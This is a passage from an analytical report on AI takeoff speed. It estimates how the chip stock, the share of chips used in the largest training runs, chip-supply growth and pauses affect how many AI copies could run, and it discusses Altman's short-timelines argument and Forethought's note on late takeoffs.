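The 2023 claim can still hold for the whole stock, but it needs a further condition. With an even split between data and parameters, the number of copies at a late takeoff compared with an early one is

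√(growth in chip stock ÷ growth in φ)

If the stock grows a hundredfold and φ stays the same, the late takeoff has ten times as many copies, as the asymmetry alone would imply, but if φ grows a hundredfold and the stock stays the same, it has a tenth as many (own arithmetic). The asymmetry is therefore a good guide to the size of the workforce only if training clusters remain a steady share of the available chips.

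The next table applies this to the same cases. The last column is the chip stock divided by the training cluster, or 1/φ, again relative to the reference case (own arithmetic).

| Case | Copies on the training cluster | Copies on all chips | Chip stock relative to the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low requirement | 0.25 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Faster spending | 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Faster software | 0.52 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
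| Pause, software research continues | 0.58 | 5.2 | 9 |
| Pause, software research stops | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1 |

In all three early takeoffs, the world could run fewer copies in total than in the reference case, because factories have had less time to make chips. In the takeoff brought forward by higher spending, the training cluster could run 60% more copies than in the reference case, but the world could run only about a quarter as many, since each copy is larger and there are fewer chips.

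That result assumes that the extra training compute comes out of a fixed supply, but companies that want larger clusters also order more chips. If their demand made the stock grow sixfold a year instead of threefold, the takeoff would still come early, but the world could run 2.4 times as many copies as in the reference case (own arithmetic).

The last column is also a rough guide to experiments, because it is proportional to the number of experiments as large as the final training run that the world could carry out at once. With a low requirement, that number is 2.4 times higher than in the reference case. If a shortage of large experiments is what limits AI research, an early takeoff of this kind could be faster than a late one, even with fewer copies.

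### The share of chips in the largest training runs

No developer publishes φ, but Epoch AI's figures allow three rough estimates. The first uses xAI's Grok 4, whose training run is the largest Epoch AI knows of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Almost 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of maximum speed would take 100 days to do that much computation.

Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were in operation. Perhaps 9 million were in operation in mid-2025, when xAI released Grok 4. If so, Grok 4's training run would have used between 1% and 2% of that stock (own arithmetic).

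Estimating from OpenAI's total compute gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with roughly half going to research and training. If a tenth of that half went to final training runs, as an estimate for 2024 suggests, and OpenAI put it all into one 100-day run a year, that run would use about 320,000 H100-equivalents, or 2% of 16 million (own arithmetic).

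A third estimate comes from the largest known data centre, which has computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s. A training run that used the whole data centre would take up about 4% of the stock (own arithmetic). A run spread over several sites could use more, and little is known about the training compute of the leading closed models since early 2025.

φ appears to have been roughly steady in recent years, as the 2023 claim requires. Epoch AI finds that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Training compute has grown faster, at fivefold a year, but Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training. Taking that third out leaves growth of about 2.9-fold a year in the size of the cluster (own arithmetic). Epoch AI also says that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024,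 which is equivalent to 3.3-fold a year. These figures cover different periods, but they suggest that the largest clusters have grown at about the same rate as the chip stock.

It may not hold for much longer. Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs, and Epoch AI expects them either to accept slower growth in training compute after 2027 or to train on more chips at once, which would raise φ. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out that training compute can grow faster than the total supply only by taking a larger fraction of it, which can't go on indefinitely.

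The leading companies' overall share of operating compute is already rising. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. If the share used for the largest training run (φ) rose in the same way, the difference between early and late takeoffs would shrink. If the chip stock tripled every year for four years, a late takeoff would have nine times as many copies as an early one with φ constant, but only about three times as many if φ rose from 2% to 20% (own arithmetic).

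### How fast the chip supply is growing

The difference also depends on how quickly factories add chips. In 2025, the AI 2027 project's *Compute Forecast* predicted that the stock of chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027. That trend gives about 22 million at the end of 2025 (own arithmetic), close to Epoch AI's figure of 20 million.

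Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when the first large orders for the H100 came in. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

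Growth in computing power may understate how fast the potential AI workforce is growing. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. If both trends continued, each year of delay would add more copies than the growth in computing power alone implies.

Rapid growth in supply is expensive to maintain. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Once the leading companies have taken up most of the existing supply, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require investment to more than double annually. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, the stock of chips would grow by a smaller percentage with each year of delay than it does now. If the stock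 only doubled every year, a four-year delay would give a late takeoff four times as many copies as an early one, instead of nine times as many, with φ constant (own arithmetic).

### Moving a model to other chips

Running a model on every chip in the world is an upper limit. A developer that trained a model on 2% of those chips could first expand to the rest of its own. OpenAI has 10–15% of the world's operating compute. If it stopped serving customers and running experiments, it could run five to seven times as many copies as the training cluster alone could. To run more, it would need chips that other companies control.

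AI chips were in short supply in 2026, and the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. A large buyer can still get a lot of compute quickly. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A company that owned the first AI able to replace researchers could probably raise that kind of money more easily, but competitors might refuse to rent to it.

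The chips also differ. Nvidia's chips supply a little over 60% of the total computing power, and Google's and Amazon's supply most of the rest. Epoch AI also tracks chips from AMD and Huawei. Software that runs well on one kind of chip usually needs adapting for another, though Anthropic already uses Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. Some chips have too little memory for a very large model, however good the software is.

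New chips take time to install. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. If takeoff lasts for years, such delays hardly matter, and the whole chip stock is the better measure of the workforce. If the fastest part lasts only a few months, most of the copies may have to run on chips the developer already controls.

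This changes the 2023 model's main result. If the copies stay on the training cluster, takeoff is faster in the faster-spending case than in the reference case. If they can spread to all the world's chips and the chip supply is fixed, the same formula gives a slower takeoff in the faster-spending case, as long as the reference case had more than about 0.4 orders of magnitude of software improvement left (this report's calculation).

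### Altman's argument for short timelines

Sam Altman's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a smaller compute overhang and easier coordination between developers as reasons to prefer short timelines. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post, sets out the case in more detail. Its two authors didn't work at OpenAI, and neither was fully convinced by the argument they were reconstructing.

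They divide it into four claims:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one, because safety research and regulation have time to keep up and developers can use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.
2. Such a takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.
3. Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
4. People can get through a short timeline with a slow takeoff safely.

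The argument needs all four. Even on this argument, long timelines with an equally slow takeoff would be better still, since people would have more time beforehand and just as much during takeoff. The case for short timelines therefore depends on whether waiting makes takeoff faster, and by how much.

For the second claim, they rely partly on politics. They expected coordination to become harder as more companies caught up and China became a competitor. In 2023 the few companies at the frontier were all Western, most of them acknowledged the risks, and training took so much compute that everyone could see who was doing it. Some of what they expected has happened. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

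The rest of the second claim, about chips, depends on what "overhang" means. If it means the number of chips in the world when AI becomes able to use them, an early takeoff has less overhang, provided that hurrying doesn't add enough chips to make up for the lost time. But overhang can also mean how far a developer can expand beyond its training cluster, which is 1/φ. By that measure, a low compute requirement leaves 2.4 times more overhang than the reference case. The largest runs in 2025 seem to have used only a few per cent of the world's chips, so a takeoff then would have left a lot of room for expansion.

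A reply to *An illustrative model* applies the second meaning to spending. The 2023 model treats the room for more investment as fixed. The reply objects that this room depends on the share of the world's chips used in the largest run, and that it doubles every couple of years as factories make more chips. Increasing spending quickly leaves less time for the room to grow, so the reply argues that the model underestimates the benefits of doing so. The author said they would try to correct this.

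The correction could be large. In the faster-spending case, the ratio of the chip stock to the training cluster is a sixth of what it is in the reference case. The reply's growth rate also looks low now. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, which doubles it in 16 months (own arithmetic). But much of that investment is a response to demand from AI companies. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and orders on that scale lead manufacturers to build more capacity. A company that hurries by buying more chips may therefore enlarge the overhang while using it up.

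### Pauses and the value of time

The forum post argues that a ban on large training runs would directly create an overhang. The clearest case is the pause with continued software research. When it ends, the chip stock is nine times larger relative to the required training run than it would otherwise have been. If developers could immediately spend what they would have spent without the pause, they could afford a run 15 times larger than takeoff requires (own arithmetic). Their first new model might then be far more capable than the last one before the pause, which is the kind of jump the post warns about.

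But a pause could also keep chips from accumulating. One commenter objects that the post treats hardware progress as fixed, although chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries and might be easier to slow than software. If chip factories also stopped for the two years in the example, the chip stock would be no larger relative to the training run than in the reference case, and all the world's chips could run 42% fewer copies (own arithmetic). The case against a pause is therefore much weaker if the pause also covers chip production.

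A pause may be worthwhile even if it makes takeoff faster. Another commenter guesses that better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, so waiting six months now would shorten takeoff by about three months. If so, waiting is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. A third commenter thinks time during takeoff is ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, in which case waiting would not be worthwhile. These figures are all guesses, but they show that people could agree on how a pause affects takeoff speed and still disagree about whether to have one.

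Another objection is that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. One commenter says takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that OpenAI is really choosing to accelerate. The commenter imagines two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%. In the other, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, the chance of survival would be 25% with acceleration and 3% without it (own arithmetic). The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the jump from 5% to 50%. In the cases above, higher spending could make takeoff either slower or faster, so acceleration has no such reliable effect.

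### Why late takeoffs might be slower

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, reaches the opposite conclusion from Altman about timelines and takeoff speed. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Forethought expects the fastest takeoff in the 2027 scenario and the slowest in the 2045 one, for two reasons.

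AI can speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or producing more of them. Software can improve fastest, and AI will probably automate work on it first. If better software is enough to cause an intelligence explosion, the explosion will probably come early. A late explosion is more likely to depend on chip production, and factories take a long time to build.

The other, more general reason is that if each improvement in AI is difficult, expensive or slow, it takes longer to reach full automation and to improve AI afterwards. In the research equation, the same difficulty slows both human researchers and the AI copies that replace them.

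This could cancel the advantage of a larger workforce. Suppose each software improvement takes the same number of copies twice as long in the late world as in the early one. To progress as fast, the late world would need four times as many copies if the parallel-work exponent is 0.5, or ten times as many if it is 0.3, which allows for limited experiments. If the chip stock tripled every year for four years at a constant φ, the late world would have nine times as many copies (own arithmetic), so the two effects could be about the same size.

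Both of Forethought's reasons concern what we could infer from learning that timelines are long. Delaying a training run doesn't make the remaining discoveries harder, but it gives factories more time to make chips. Someone could therefore expect takeoff to be slower in worlds where AI arrives late, and still think that deliberately delaying AI would make takeoff faster.
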